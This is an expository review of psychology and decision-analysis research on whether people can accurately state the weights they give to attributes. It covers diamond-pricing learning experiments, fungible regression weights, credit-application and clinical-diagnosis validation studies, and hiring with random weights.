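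If power and speed were uncorrelated, the first two indices would agree exactly, and the other three would equal their square. With a correlation of .9, top speed can be nearly as important as power, half as important, almost worthless or harmful, depending on the index. The relative weight gives it a negative share of the variance. Richard Darlington concluded in 1968 that the idea of an attribute's independent contribution to variance has no meaning when attributes are correlated. The average contribution avoids negative shares, and its values add up to the total explained variance, here .26. It divides up the variance tidily, but it cannot show whether an attribute counts for or against an option, and it is no evidence about what people have in mind when asked how important an attribute is.

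Berndt Brehmer and Gunilla Qvarnström tested that in 1976 by telling people the ratio of the weights on two attributes, rather than asking them for weights, and then examining their judgments. If the instructions make one attribute twice as important as the other, and the two are uncorrelated and equally spread, a person who thinks of a weight as a slope will make judgments that rise twice as fast with the first attribute as with the second. The judgments of a person who thinks of a weight as a share of variance will rise only about 1.4 times as fast, because variance is proportional to the square of the slope. According to John and Edwards, the participants' judgments matched the slope interpretation.

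Neal Schmitt, Bryan Coyle and Bruce Saari ran two similar studies with three attributes in 1977. Some participants got no information about the task, while others got the true validity coefficients, regression weights or relative weights. Composites inferred from participants' judgments agreed better with the true composites when participants had received validity coefficients or regression weights than when they had received relative weights. Participants apparently used whatever numbers they received as slopes, which works badly for relative weights because they are shares of variance.

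Both studies are evidence against the idea that people mean share of variance when they state weights. Neither shows whether they mean the regression weight or the validity coefficient, which is the distinction that matters when attributes are correlated. John and Edwards favor the validity coefficient, based on a 1978 experiment by Schmitt. In it, the validity coefficients were all between .42 and .53, the regression weights ranged from −.15 to .63, and people stated nearly equal weights. This is weak evidence, because people who had learned nothing about the weights might also have stated nearly equal ones. Holzworth's *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (1999) summarizes three experiments by Schmitt and Arthur Dudycha in which 120 students tended to weight attributes equally in their judgments whether or not that was appropriate.

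Suppressor variables offer a sharper test, because a person who knows only the validity coefficients cannot use them. In one of the studies that Holzworth lists, Bengt-Åke and Kerstin Armelius gave 24 students 100 trials on a task with a suppressor. Ten predicted better than they could have from the validity coefficients alone. Paul Muchinsky and Dudycha tested 200 students and found that they used a suppressor only when the attributes had meaningful labels and the outcome was hard to predict. So some people learn more about correlated attributes than how each one correlates with the outcome. But these studies examined predictions, and the same people might still report something like a validity coefficient if asked for a weight.

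### How the index changed the verdict

The difference between slopes and shares of variance explains part of the early pessimism about stated weights. If a person's judgments follow weights of .50, .30 and .20 on uncorrelated attributes, the shares of variance are .66, .24 and .11. A researcher who compares the person's honest report of those weights with the shares of variance will conclude that the person underrates the main attribute and overrates the minor ones.

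In Slovic's 1969 study, two stockbrokers divided 100 points among companies' features, and Slovic compared the points with two indices computed from the brokers' judgments. The points closely matched the size of each feature's effect on the judgments, but they were more even than each feature's share of the variance, which depends on the squared effect. In a 1970 study of forecasts of economic growth in poor countries, David Summers and colleagues also found that stated weights were more even than relative weights. Brehmer and Qvarnström attributed the mismatches in both studies to the choice of index and concluded that the participants had known their own policies.

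Collinearity can also make statistical weights unreliable. In 1967 Stuart Oskamp asked clinicians how much weight they gave to each of 13 scales of a personality test when judging whether patients were in hospital for psychiatric reasons. Their answers agreed well with the validity coefficients, but analyses with relative weights gave inconsistent results. Some of the scales were almost duplicates. John and Edwards report typical correlations in the middle to high .80s for one pair, and they recommend discounting the relative weights. This is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if someone had chosen between the two measures before seeing which one agreed with the clinicians.

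Stated and statistical weights can still disagree when a better index is used. When Slovic, Dan Fleissner and Scott Bauman repeated the stockbroker study with eight features in 1972, they compared stated weights with effect sizes rather than shares of variance. The average stated weights correlated .79 with the average effect sizes for business students but only .34 for brokers.

### Using stated weights as validity coefficients

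If people's answers are really validity coefficients, an analyst can put them straight into a composite or first convert them into regression weights.

Using the validity coefficients directly as weights loses little accuracy in the dealer's case. Weights of .5 and .4 give a composite that correlates .47 with price, compared with .51 for least squares. With uncorrelated attributes there is no loss. The loss is larger when a suppressor is present, because its validity coefficient is zero and it drops out of the composite. Waller and Jones, in *Correlation Weights in Multiple Regression*, derive the conditions under which these composites are most and least similar to the least-squares ones. Researchers disagree about how often the favorable conditions hold. Jason Dana and Dawes concluded from simulations in 2004 that social scientists should nearly always weight attributes equally or by their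 validity coefficients. Nelson partly replicated the simulations with values restricted to a plausible range for social science, found that the simple weights could perform quite differently, and advised researchers not to abandon least squares.

Newman proposed the conversion in 1977. The analyst substitutes the person's stated weights for the validity coefficients in the regression equations, then solves for the regression weights using the actual correlations among the attributes. Multiplying all the stated weights by the same positive number doesn't change how the composite ranks options, so the person only needs to judge the ratios between the weights.

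The conversion is very sensitive. If the dealer rates power at 50 and top speed at 40, the resulting weights have the same proportions as .74 and −.26. With power at 50, any top-speed rating below 45 becomes a negative weight. She might have meant only that speed matters slightly less than power, but the composite will subtract points for speed. A ridge constant of .2 lowers the threshold to 37.5, which helps, but the weights still depend heavily on small differences between rough numbers.

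John and Edwards first tested the method, using both least squares and ridge regression for the conversion. Four students learned the diamond task in which color and clarity correlated .86, and both versions did well. But composites from every kind of weight had median correlations of at least .94 with the true ones, so this task was unlikely to reveal a bad method. Four other students learned the task in which color and clarity correlated −.95 and cut and carat correlated −.74. For all four, the converted weights produced composites further from the true ones than any other weights did, although the ridge version did better than the least-squares version.

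The method probably failed in the second task because it distorts even correct judgments of relative weight. Suppose a student correctly reported that color mattered eight times as much as clarity. The method would treat 8 and 1 as validity coefficients and, given the correlation of −.95 between the attributes, convert them into weights in the ratio 8.95 to 8.6. Because the attributes are so negatively correlated, nearly equal weights cancel out most of the information in both. The student could not have given the answer the method required, because clarity's validity coefficient was negative and ratio judgments are always positive. John and Edwards called the results moderately encouraging, which seems generous because the method succeeded only in the easy task.

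Conversion also assumes that people make no allowance for the overlap between attributes. If a dealer has already marked down top speed because it mostly repeats what power tells her, converting her weights marks it down a second time. People may be poor at making this allowance themselves. In another Armelius and Armelius study in Holzworth's bibliography, 82 students estimated the correlation between two attributes after a learning task, and their estimates were about half the true values. But in a smaller study, people who had to reproduce the relationship did so almost perfectly. Before converting a person's weights, an analyst would need to know whether that person judged each attribute alone or with the others held constant.

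### Many sets of weights, one level of accuracy

Larger samples reduce sampling error, but they do not remove the flat maximum. Even in a whole population, very different weights can predict almost as well as the best ones. Waller (2008), in *Fungible weights in multiple regression*, calls such weights fungible, meaning interchangeable. With three or more attributes, every set of weights except the least-squares set has infinitely many alternatives that explain exactly the same share of the variance.

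UCLA's *How can I generate fungible regression weights* uses a drop in explained variance of only .005. Suppose three attributes all correlate .8 with each other and have validity coefficients of .54, .52 and .50. The best weights are .30, .20 and .10. Each of the other sets below explains about .005 less variance.

| First attribute | Second attribute | Third attribute | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
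| .30 | .20 | .10 | .316 |
| .41 | .09 | .10 | .311 |
| .19 | .31 | .10 | .311 |
| .30 | .09 | .21 | .311 |
| .19 | .20 | .21 | .311 |

The last row reverses the order of importance. A person who stated those weights would lose almost no accuracy but would fail a test that compared them with the least-squares weights. *Locating the Extrema of Fungible Regression Weights* (Waller and Jones, 2009) gives methods for finding the sets of weights in a family that are most and least similar to the least-squares weights, and applies them to a model of executive pay. An analyst can use these extremes to see how much the weights could change for a given loss of accuracy, which a confidence interval does not show.

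Weights can be fungible without being equally true. In the example, enough data would show that .30, .20 and .10 predict best. But the weights that predict best may not be the ones a researcher wants to know, because regression weights also pick up the effects of omitted variables that are correlated with the attributes. If luxury cars burn more fuel and the dealer's records do not include luxury, fuel economy may get a negative weight even though buyers will pay extra for it. A dealer who gives fuel economy a positive weight will then predict prices slightly worse than the regression but describe buyers' preferences more accurately.

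Changing the options can also make interchangeable weights produce different composites. The composites from the second and third rows of the table correlate .97, but they would correlate only .71 if the attributes were uncorrelated. A researcher can avoid much of this difficulty by constructing cases with uncorrelated attributes, as Slovic did for the stockbrokers. This makes the weights easier to estimate and bad weights easier to detect, but it means asking people about combinations they may rarely meet in practice.

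## Experiments that teach people known weights

Researchers who construct the cases can also set the correct weights, which gives them a standard for checking the weights people state. The lack of such a standard had long held up the study of stated weights. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, anyone can check the forecasts by counting the days it rained. John and Edwards point out that values had no such convenient standard. Researchers treated values like attitudes, which cannot be right or wrong, and mostly compared one set of a person's answers with another.

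These experiments teach people a rule for valuing options and then ask them for its weights. A computer describes an option, the person guesses what it is worth, and the computer displays the "true" worth, which it calculates from weights the researcher has chosen. After about a hundred guesses, an interviewer asks the person how important each attribute is. The researcher can then compare the answers with the weights the computer used.

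John and von Winterfeldt (1982), in *Learning and Recovering Additive and Multiplicative Value Functions*, defend this step by arguing that values can be checked. People make decisions for a purpose, and it is often possible to see later whether a decision served that purpose. They also argue that people learn their values, sometimes from an organization's instructions and sometimes from the consequences of what they do. For example, a trainee who buys stones for a jeweler learns from mistakes what a carat is worth. If values often form in this way, a researcher can teach values in the laboratory to people who have none on the subject yet, and use those values as the standard.

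But a student who learns that carats add more than color to a diamond's price has learned a fact about a computer program, which may not reflect her own preferences. Reporting that fact doesn't show that she could say how much salary should count against free time in her own choice of job. Edwards faced this harder kind of question when he advised the Los Angeles school board on desegregation. His analysis scored only seven plans on 144 dimensions, so he couldn't infer weights from the members' overall opinions of the plans and asked for ratio judgments instead. The members managed the task and found it, in the words of John and Edwards, "somewhat therapeutic", but they hadn't learned the right weights from feedback, and nobody could check their answers.

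John and Edwards describe accuracy in the laboratory only as a necessary condition for accuracy in cases like the school board's, and the design cannot support a stronger claim. If people could not report weights they had just learned, there would be little reason to trust the weights they state on harder questions. But accurate reports show only that people can put weights into numbers once they have them, and a school board may not have any until the analyst asks.

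### A test with overlapping attributes

In Neal Schmitt's 1978 experiment, people predicted students' grade averages from three or four attributes: quantitative ability, verbal ability, responsibility and past achievement. Schmitt asked for weights in three ways (dividing 100 points, rating each attribute on a ten-point scale, and ratio judgments) and inferred a fourth set from the predictions by regression. The four methods did equally well on a matching index with three attributes or four, early and late in the session, and with or without the right answer shown after each prediction. John and Edwards called this strong evidence that people can state weights directly.

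They also explained why the evidence was weaker than it looked. Two pairs of attributes in the four-attribute task correlated .78, and each three-attribute task contained one such pair. These correlations made the optimal weights doubtful, because some were negative even though each attribute alone predicted higher grades. John and Edwards argue that a bigger problem is that almost any weights produce similar composites when attributes are so highly correlated. Schmitt would therefore have struggled to tell good weights from poor ones even if the optimal weights had been clear.

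### Diamonds with uncorrelated attributes

John and Edwards designed their own study without knowing of Schmitt's, and their first experiment avoided the overlap. Nine psychology students at the University of Southern California each priced 100 imaginary diamonds on a screen. Each stone had ratings from 0 to 10 for cut, color, clarity and carat weight. The computer drew the ratings independently, so the attributes were almost uncorrelated, and it calculated the prices from the rule

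price = 400 × carat + 200 × cut + 100 × clarity + 50 × color + 500 + random error

The error had a standard deviation of 300, small compared with the spread of the prices (about 1,360). A student who knew the rule exactly could have reached an achievement of about .98. After the last stone, each student ranked the four attributes and then made ratio judgments.

The students were not very good at pricing. Their median achievement rose from .68 over the first 50 stones to .76 over the last 50, but looking only at carats would have given .84. They had learned the rule but applied it inconsistently. The weights in their prices had a median matching index of .97, while their median consistency over the last 50 stones was .80. Multiplying these two figures by .97, the highest achievement the attributes allowed in this sample, gives .75, close to the .76 the students achieved.

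Their stated weights also did well. The table compares composites built from different weights with those built from the optimal weights. The last row is a calculation for exactly uncorrelated attributes.

| Weights | Correlation with the optimal composites |
|---|---|
| Inferred from students' prices (median) | .97 |
| Ratio judgments (median) | .94 |
| Ranking (median) | .94 |
| Carat alone | .86 |
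| Equal | .76 |
| Random positive weights (average) | .69 |

This is a much better test than Schmitt's, because someone who didn't know the weights would have scored visibly lower. It is also the clearest evidence in these experiments that people can report weights they have learned, but it doesn't show that they can report more than the order of the weights. Rank-sum weights in the correct order would have scored .97 and the correct ratios 1.00, yet the students' ratio judgments scored no higher than their rankings. The ratio judgments also fit the students' own prices no better than the rankings did (median correlations of .70 and .72, respectively).

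The students also differed in a way the medians don't show. Six stated weights that fitted both the rule and their own prices. The other three had learned to price well, but their stated weights fitted neither. All three put cut first, although carats counted for twice as much. John and Edwards doubted that these students were unaware of the rule, because their prices followed it so closely. They also doubted that the students had misunderstood the request, because ranking four attributes by importance is a simple task.

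Perhaps these students were reporting what they believed about real diamonds, as John and Edwards also suggest. Prior beliefs do affect how people learn in such tasks. In a 1977 dissertation listed in Holzworth's bibliography, Leonard Adelman found that people learned well from seeing the right answers when the attributes' names suggested the correct relationships, but poorly when the names were misleading. In the diamond experiment, prior beliefs would have affected the answers later, when the interviewer asked about importance. A person can know one thing about diamonds in general and another about the hundred just priced, and "importance" could refer to either.

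A student who put cut first and carats second, with the other two attributes in the right order, would still have scored about .89 on the matching index, better than equal weights or carats alone. So a student can score fairly well and still be wrong about the most important attribute.

John and Edwards noticed that all three of these students were women, while all five men stated valid weights. If sex made no difference, the three failures would all fall among the four women about once in 21 times. But this is one of many patterns they could have noticed after seeing the data, and they asked for more evidence before drawing conclusions. Later results give little support to a sex difference. In John and von Winterfeldt's two-attribute experiment, at least five of the eight students who learned additive rules were women, and composites from the eight students' stated weights correlated .97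 with the true values on average.

Six successes among nine people are compatible with a true success rate from about 30% to 93%. In 1980, John, Edwards and Collins taught another group a rule for pricing diamonds with weights in the same proportions (8:4:2:1), using either 60 or 120 stones. John and von Winterfeldt report that the students' prices had a median correlation of .93 with the true ones, and that direct judgments of importance were as accurate as pricing out and trade-offs, the methods that decision theory formally justifies.

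### Diamonds with correlated attributes

In their second experiment, John and Edwards restored the correlations between attributes. Four students did a positive task, in which color and clarity correlated .86, and four did a negative task, in which color and clarity correlated −.95 and cut and carats −.74. In the positive task, the full rule added 60 for color, 40 for carats, 20 for clarity and nothing for cut. In the negative task, it added 80 for color, 60 for carats, 30 for cut and 10 for clarity. Both rules contained more random error than the first experiment's, so even predictions made with the best weights could correlate only .82 to .84 with the prices.

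After the pricing, each student stated weights by ranking, ratio judgments, pricing out and trade-offs. The researchers computed four more sets of weights, two by regression on the students' prices and two by Newman's conversion of the ratio judgments. The interviewer required the four stated rankings to agree and explained any contradiction. Only three contradictions arose, all minor, and the students wanted to correct them. The four methods therefore agreed partly because the procedure required it.

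A composite's matching index is its correlation with price divided by the best attainable correlation. With the positive correlation, all eight sets of weights did well, with median matching indices from .94 to 1.00. But poor weights would also have done well, since equal weights would have scored about .90 and color alone about .93.

With the negative correlations, the results fell apart. The table shows what happened to each of the four students.

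| Student | Achievement, first and last 50 stones | Learned the rule? | Which weights matched the rule better |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-1 | .39, then .06 | No | Stated |
| N-2 | Little change | No | Stated |
| N-3 | .38, then .69 | Yes | No difference; both very good |
| N-4 | Little change | Yes | Inferred from prices |

The first two students did not learn the weights, so they cannot show whether people can report weights they have learned. They stated better weights than their prices revealed, the reverse of the three students who put cut first. These two students may have priced too erratically for a regression to find much of a policy. That leaves one student whose stated weights were excellent and one whose stated weights were far from a rule the student had apparently learned. John and Edwards reasonably call the comparison inconclusive. No student's weights except N-3's matched the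 rule better than color alone did.

This failure matters more than a failed condition in a small experiment usually would because, as McClelland argued, choosers tend to face negative correlations once the dominated options are gone. Wrong weights also do the most harm when correlations are negative. Equal weights match the rule at .76 in the first experiment and .90 with the positive correlation, but only .33 with the negative ones.

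A single mistake can also matter much more in the negative task. Suppose the attributes are equally spread, a student ranks them correctly except for exchanging color and clarity, and an analyst converts the ranks into rank-sum weights. The student's composites then correlate .97 with the true ones in the positive task but −.36 in the negative task, where most of the stones the student rates highly are cheap. The correct order gives .99 in both tasks. Exchanging color and carats, the two most important attributes, still gives .92 in the negative task. But someone who misjudges which of two opposed attributes matters will choose badly, while the same mistake would make little difference if the attributes rose and fell together.

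It may also explain why the positive task seemed so much easier to learn. Color and clarity were hard to separate in both tasks, because students rarely saw a stone that was good on one and bad on the other in the positive task, or good on both in the negative task. Students who confused the two could still price stones well in the positive task, but not in the negative one. Their prices were also less consistent in the negative task, where the median correlations with composites built from the various weights were no higher than .63, compared with .78 to .88 in the second half of the positive task.

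### Rules that are not weighted sums

All of these rules were additive, and the students only had to report weights. John and von Winterfeldt asked whether an analyst could also discover the form of a rule, by teaching some students rules in which the attributes interact. For two attributes scored from 0 to 1, their rules had the form

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + (1 − w₁ − w₂)x₁x₂

If the two weights sum to 1, the last term disappears and the rule is additive. If they sum to less than 1, the attributes complement each other, so a large stone is worth little unless its quality is also good. If they sum to more than 1, a strength on one attribute can make up for a weakness on the other. The table gives approximate values for the three rules with equal weights, on the experiment's scale from $10 to $10,000.

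| Rule | Each weight | Best on one attribute, worst on the other | Halfway on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | .50 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Complementing | .09 | $900 | $2,950 |
| Substituting | .91 | $9,100 | $7,050 |

There were also an additive rule with weights in the ratio 4:1 and a complementing rule with a ratio of about 2:1. Four students learned each of the five rules from 100 stones described by quality and size, without random error. The students could earn up to $10 for good performance. After the trouble with cut, the experimenters warned them that outside ideas about diamond prices would only hurt their performance. Each student then met one of two decision analysts, an experienced professional or a second-year graduate student, who did not know which rule the student had learned. The two analysts did about equally well.

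The students learned the rules almost perfectly, including the ones with interactions. For additive rules, composites built from the importance ratios they reported correlated about .97 or .98 with the true values. For the 4:1 rule, equal weights would have correlated .86 and random positive weights about .77, so the students' ratios clearly reflected something they had learned.

For the other rules, the correlations were between .92 and .94. Errors in the weights explain little of this shortfall, because under the complementing rule with equal weights, even the best possible weighted sum correlates only .95 with the true values. Composites with correlations this high can still misprice particular stones by a lot. For the stone they priced worst, the additive composites were off by about $5,000 on average, half the scale. Such a stone is typically excellent on one attribute and poor on the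 other, and a buyer using a complementing rule would badly overpay for it at the composite's price.

The analysts also asked the students to price particular stones, including one with the best quality and smallest size and one with the worst quality and largest size. From those two prices they could calculate both weights without assuming that the weights summed to 1. For the complementing and substituting rules with equal weights, this reduced the average worst error to $1,270 and $1,800. For the additive rules, it increased the average worst errors to $3,630 and $2,080, compared with $1,100 and $880 for the importance ratios. A method that allows for interactions can mistake random variation in someone's answers for interactions. The analysts correctly identified the form of 10 of the 12 rules with interactions, but only 2 of the 8 additive rules. This test is harsh on additive rules because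 it requires the estimated interaction to be exactly zero.

John and von Winterfeldt suggest a compromise in which the analyst collects importance ratios as usual and adds one question about the value of an option that is halfway up the scale on every attribute. If the person places it far from the middle of the value scale, a weighted sum is probably the wrong model and the analyst should ask more questions. The extra question seems worth asking because it tests whether a weighted sum is appropriate, and choosing the weights more carefully can't fix the problem if it isn't.

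A second experiment used all four diamond attributes and ten students, two for each rule. All ten learned to set prices that correlated above .96 with the true prices. Two of them had learned an additive rule with weights in the ratio 4:3:2:1. When reporting their weights, one ranked the attributes correctly and gave the first 5.3 times the weight of the last. The other called all four equally important. But that student's prices correlated more than .98 with the true ones, and equal weights would have reached only .91, so the student was using unequal weights while reporting equal ones. John and Edwards had seen the same kind of failure in three of their nine students.

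When the four-attribute rule included interactions, none of the methods reliably recovered even the order of the weights. Students who had learned equal weights gave importance ratios as high as 4.5 to 1. The problem may be the question they were asked. Under a complementing rule, a better cut adds little to a small, cloudy stone and a lot to a large, clear one, so "how important is cut?" has no single answer. The weights that the students failed to report were the values of stones with one perfect attribute and the others at their worst. In the unequal complementing rule, these values ranged from about $200 to $800 on a $10,000 scale, and the students would have seen very few such stones.

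### What larger samples add

John and his colleagues tested a total of 47 students on 13 rules in their 1978 and 1982 experiments. Some studies comparing weighting methods have tested far more people, such as the 200 in a study of nuclear waste sites, *Comparison of weighting judgments in multiattribute utility measurement*, but those people had not been taught a rule to report. Psychologists have also taught rules to large samples of people and studied their predictions. These experiments cannot show whether people state weights accurately, but they do show what people have learned by the time someone asks for their weights, and which conditions help them learn.

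The closest parallel to the first diamond experiment is a 1965 study in Holzworth's bibliography. Cameron Peterson, Kenneth Hammond and David Summers gave 57 people 200 trials with three attributes whose optimal weights were .50, .33 and .17. The weights in people's predictions averaged .41, .33 and .21, which is the right order but too close together. These figures imply a matching index of about .94, the same as the median for the stated weights in the diamond experiment. The result is much less impressive here, because equal weights would have scored .93. In another study by the same researchers, 29 nurses learned the order of three weights within 20 trials. After 100 trials the researchers reversed the weights without telling them, and the nurses needed more than 40 further trials to learn the new order. People who state out-of-date weights may therefore be honestly reporting what they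 have learned so far.

Weights also seem to be easier to learn when they differ greatly. In 1963, C. N. Uhl gave 80 students tasks with weights ranging from equal on three attributes to all on one. The students did worst when the weights differed slightly, a little better when they were equal, and much better when they differed greatly. The main diamond rule, with weights of 8:4:2:1, was therefore a favorable case. Many practical questions involve attributes of similar importance. People are less likely to learn the order of such attributes, but getting it wrong also matters less if the attributes are positively correlated.

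The bibliography contains only indirect evidence on negative correlations. In 1976, Kerstin and Bengt-Åke Armelius gave 82 students two-attribute tasks with a suppressor variable and found that the sign of the correlation between the attributes determined how consistently the students judged. This makes it less likely that the trouble in the diamond experiment was peculiar to four people, but it cannot show how well such people would describe what they had learned.

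People may also fail to learn weights because of how they are taught. Seeing the right answer after each guess is a slow way to learn when the answers contain random error, because a good rule will often appear to be wrong. Peterson and Pitz (1985), in *Explicit cue weighting in a prediction task*, found that most people tried one hypothesis about the weights after another, more or less at random. In their second experiment, people who failed had usually tried suitable weights but dropped them after too few trials. Neal Schmitt, Bryan Coyle and L. King found in two experiments with 160 students that trial-by-trial answers made judgments less consistent, while information about the task improved matching. John and Edwards's two unsuccessful learners might have done better if someone had told them the rule. But the experiment would then have tested their memory for a verbal instruction, the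 same kind of memory that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had used to explain the accurate weights of clinicians and stockbrokers.

Some people may not have a single set of weights to report. Hiroshi Azuma and Lee Cronbach concluded in 1966 that learners divide a task into regions and find a separate rule for each, so weights calculated over all the trials are only a first approximation to what they are doing. The Armeliuses asked people at several points during two-attribute tasks how they made their predictions. About 70% described a systematic rule, and the rest gave incomplete or inconsistent ones. Roughly half the rules covered the whole range of both attributes, while the others changed from one part of the range to another. A person whose rule changes in this way can say how important an attribute is only by averaging, and may average over different cases than the researcher has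 in mind.

Asking people how sure they are does not easily identify those whose weights are wrong. In another of the Armeliuses' experiments, 50 students' confidence was closely related to how well they thought they were predicting but unrelated to how well they actually predicted.

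## Tests against credit records, diagnoses and job choices

Outside the laboratory nobody sets the correct weights, so researchers have to check stated weights against an existing standard. This may be an outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan; an institution's model, such as a bank's formula for setting credit limits; or a later choice, such as the job an applicant took. A bank's formula is weaker evidence than a repayment record because it is partly an opinion about borrowers. A job choice shows what someone did, which may not be what suited them best. John and von Winterfeldt argue that values can be checked because decisions have purposes, and their argument applies most directly to outcomes.

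### Students against a bank's formula

Eils and John (1978), in *A Criterion Validation of Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, asked 72 students at two Los Angeles universities to judge ten applicants for a bank credit card. The students worked in groups of three, and none claimed specific knowledge of how lenders evaluate credit. They saw ten attributes of each applicant, including credit rating, age, spendable monthly funds, marital status and years in the same job. One attribute combined whether the applicant owned or rented a home, had a telephone and held an oil company's credit card.

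Twelve of the 24 groups judged each applicant as a whole and set a credit limit between $500 and $3,500. The other twelve scored every applicant from 0 to 100 on every attribute. They then weighted the attributes by ranking them, by making ratio judgments and by rating each one from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (highly important). Eils and John added equal weights for comparison. Half the groups of each type had 15 minutes of training in how to handle disagreement, which warned them against majority votes and giving way just to avoid conflict. The trained groups did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 1% level.

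The bank's formula had two parts. An income score depended mainly on the applicant's disposable monthly income. A stability score came from a statistical analysis of 4,000 good accounts and 4,000 bad ones that the bank had opened between 1970 and 1972. The formula set a credit limit from the income score, then raised or lowered it according to the stability score. Bank officers could override this limit. The table shows how well, on average, the twelve groups' composites correlated with four standards: the income score, the stability score, the formula's limit and the limit the officers granted.

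| Standard | Ratio judgments | Ratings | Ranking | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | .60 | .76 | .79 | .80 |
| Income score | .53 | .58 | .56 | .49 |
| Stability score | .16 | .27 | .36 | .49 |
| Limit granted by the bank | .47 | .50 | .49 | .47 |

The groups that scored the attributes separately agreed better with the bank's full formula than the groups that judged applicants as wholes, even when their scores were weighted by ratio judgments, the worst of their stated weights. This difference in method accounted for 36% of the variance in the groups' results. But the stated weights added nothing to the advantage, and simply adding up the scores would have matched the bank's formula much better than weighting them by the ratio judgments.

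Eils and John explain that the groups knew little about good weights, and that the simpler methods did less harm because they gave flatter weights. With ratio judgments, a group can weight one attribute many times more than another, so a mistaken belief can dominate the composite. They conclude that it is safer to ask people for less information when those people know little. The same institute published this result in the same month as the review in which John and Edwards called stated weights accurate, and Richard John was an author of both.

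The groups' weights did, however, contain some information about the stability score. Composites from the ratio judgments correlated .69 with the equally weighted composites, which correlated .49 with the stability score. If the differences between the two composites were unrelated to the score, the ratio composites would have correlated about .69 × .49 = .34 with it. The next table shows the same calculation for the rankings, whose composites correlated .93 with the equally weighted ones. The calculation is approximate because the correlations are averages over groups.

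| Standard | Ratio judgments, if uninformative | Ratio judgments, actual | Ranking, if uninformative | Ranking, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | .55 | .60 | .74 | .79 |
| Income score | .34 | .53 | .46 | .56 |
| Stability score | .34 | .16 | .46 | .36 |

The students' judgments of importance therefore moved their composites closer to the income score and further from the stability score, the only standard based on how borrowers had behaved. The two scores correlated −.29 across the ten applicants, so weights that moved the composites toward one would tend to move them away from the other. Still, the pattern suggests that the students knew more about who could afford a card than about who would be a good customer.

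A single attribute did as well as any set of weights. The attribute combining home, telephone and oil company card correlated .81 with the full formula, and marital status correlated .70. Eils and John take this as further evidence that the groups' weights were poor. But they picked these attributes after seeing the results, and with only ten applicants, the best of ten unrelated attributes would correlate about .5 with the formula by chance.

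Having only ten applicants limits the other results too. A correlation of .80 over ten cases has a 95% confidence interval from about .34 to .95. Averaging over twelve groups doesn't narrow the interval, because every group judged the same ten people. The gap between equal weights and ratio judgments is more reliable than either correlation alone, since both come from the same applicants, but a different ten might have produced a smaller gap or none. The study also could not compare stated weights with fitted ones, because a regression with ten attributes fits any ten credit limits perfectly, whatever the true weights are.

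### What agreement with a bank proves

Eils and John argue that the bank's formula reflects, with some accuracy, how applicants' characteristics relate to loan outcomes. On this view, a group that agrees with the formula has made good use of its members' experience. That is plausible for the stability score but much less so for the income score, which expresses a policy about how much to lend at a given income, and a group could disagree with that policy without being wrong.

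Even the stability score is an imperfect guide to repayment. The bank could observe only the accounts it had opened, so the analysis had no information about how rejected applicants would have behaved. If a group favored the kind of applicant the bank always turned down, it would appear mistaken, and the bank's records could not be used to check whether it was right. Some attributes may also predict well even though a lender should ignore them. In 1974 the US Congress outlawed discrimination by marital status in lending. A group that gave marital status no weight would have agreed less with the bank's formula but come closer to what the law required.

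*Evaluating credit applications* (Stillwell, Barron and Edwards, 1983) also used credit decisions to validate techniques for eliciting weights. *Utility Analysis of Five Weighting Methods for Making Consumer Loan Decisions* (1992) used a better standard, the classification of 443 actual loans as good or bad accounts. It compared five ways of weighting eleven attributes and tested each on loans that had not been used to set the weights. The methods differed in how many bad loans they accepted and how many good ones they rejected. When the analysis took the value of these errors into account, the two best methods were equal weights and the weighted application blank, which gives each answer on a form points according to how well it separated good from bad cases in the past.

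None of the five methods used stated weights, so the study provides only a benchmark for a loan officer's weights, though one that would be hard to beat. If weights fitted to hundreds of loans hardly improve on equal ones, a person's opinions about importance can help only a little, while strong but mistaken opinions could do a lot of harm.

### Clinicians and personality tests

The strongest field evidence that experts know the right weights comes from Oskamp's 1967 study of psychiatric and medical patients, which John and Edwards describe. In the study, 21 clinicians with doctorates and 24 graduate students diagnosed 200 patients from their profiles on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a widely used questionnaire. They judged half the profiles again a month later so that Oskamp could measure their reliability.

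Oskamp compared the judges' stated weights with two sets of validity coefficients, one based on the judges' own diagnoses and the other on the patients' actual diagnoses. In order and relative size, the stated weights closely matched the coefficients for the actual diagnoses, about as well as the weights implicit in the judges' own diagnoses did. The judges also reported using about as many scales as were significantly related to the patients' actual diagnoses. Oskamp concluded that the judges "knew what they were doing".

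These clinicians had an advantage over the students who evaluated credit applicants. Clinicians learn what each scale is supposed to detect, and the test's designers chose many of the questions because psychiatric patients answered them differently from other people. A clinician could therefore state reasonable weights from a textbook without having learned anything from patients. Those weights would still have criterion validity, which doesn't depend on where the weights came from. But the clinicians' accuracy gives little reason to expect the same in fields where nobody has published what each attribute predicts.

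The standard is closer to an outcome than a bank's formula is, because each patient was in hospital for either a psychiatric or a medical reason. It still depends on the hospital's diagnosis, which may have missed psychiatric problems in patients admitted for medical ones. A more serious limitation is that Oskamp did not report how well composites built from the different weights agreed. The scales overlapped so much that equal weights might have produced almost the same diagnoses. On another task with the same questionnaire, distinguishing neurosis from psychosis, Dawes reports that weights inferred from clinicians' judgments predicted about as well as random ones. The clinicians in Oskamp's study may have known the weights well without this making their diagnoses much more accurate.

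### Hiring by experts, by chance and by one's own rule

Personnel records offer larger samples. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, used data on 847 candidates for management jobs at a financial services company and a food retailer. Psychologists with doctorates had used interviews, tests and group exercises to rate each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership, communication and motivation. They then combined the seven ratings in their heads into an overall rating. The standard was supervisors' later ratings of the candidates' job performance, which are an outcome but also another person's opinion.

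Yu and Kuncel replaced the psychologists' final step with random weights. In one simulation they drew seven weights between 0 and .5 and applied them to every candidate. In the other they drew new weights for each candidate. They repeated each simulation 10,000 times to see the full range of results. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had reported only the average for their random weights.

Random weights that stayed the same for every candidate reliably predicted performance better than the psychologists did. In two of the three samples, the psychologists' accuracy fell within the range for weights that changed at random from one candidate to the next. This weakens a common defense of expert judgment, that experts vary their weights because they see what matters about each individual. If they varied them for that reason, their predictions should have been clearly more accurate than those from randomly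 varying weights.

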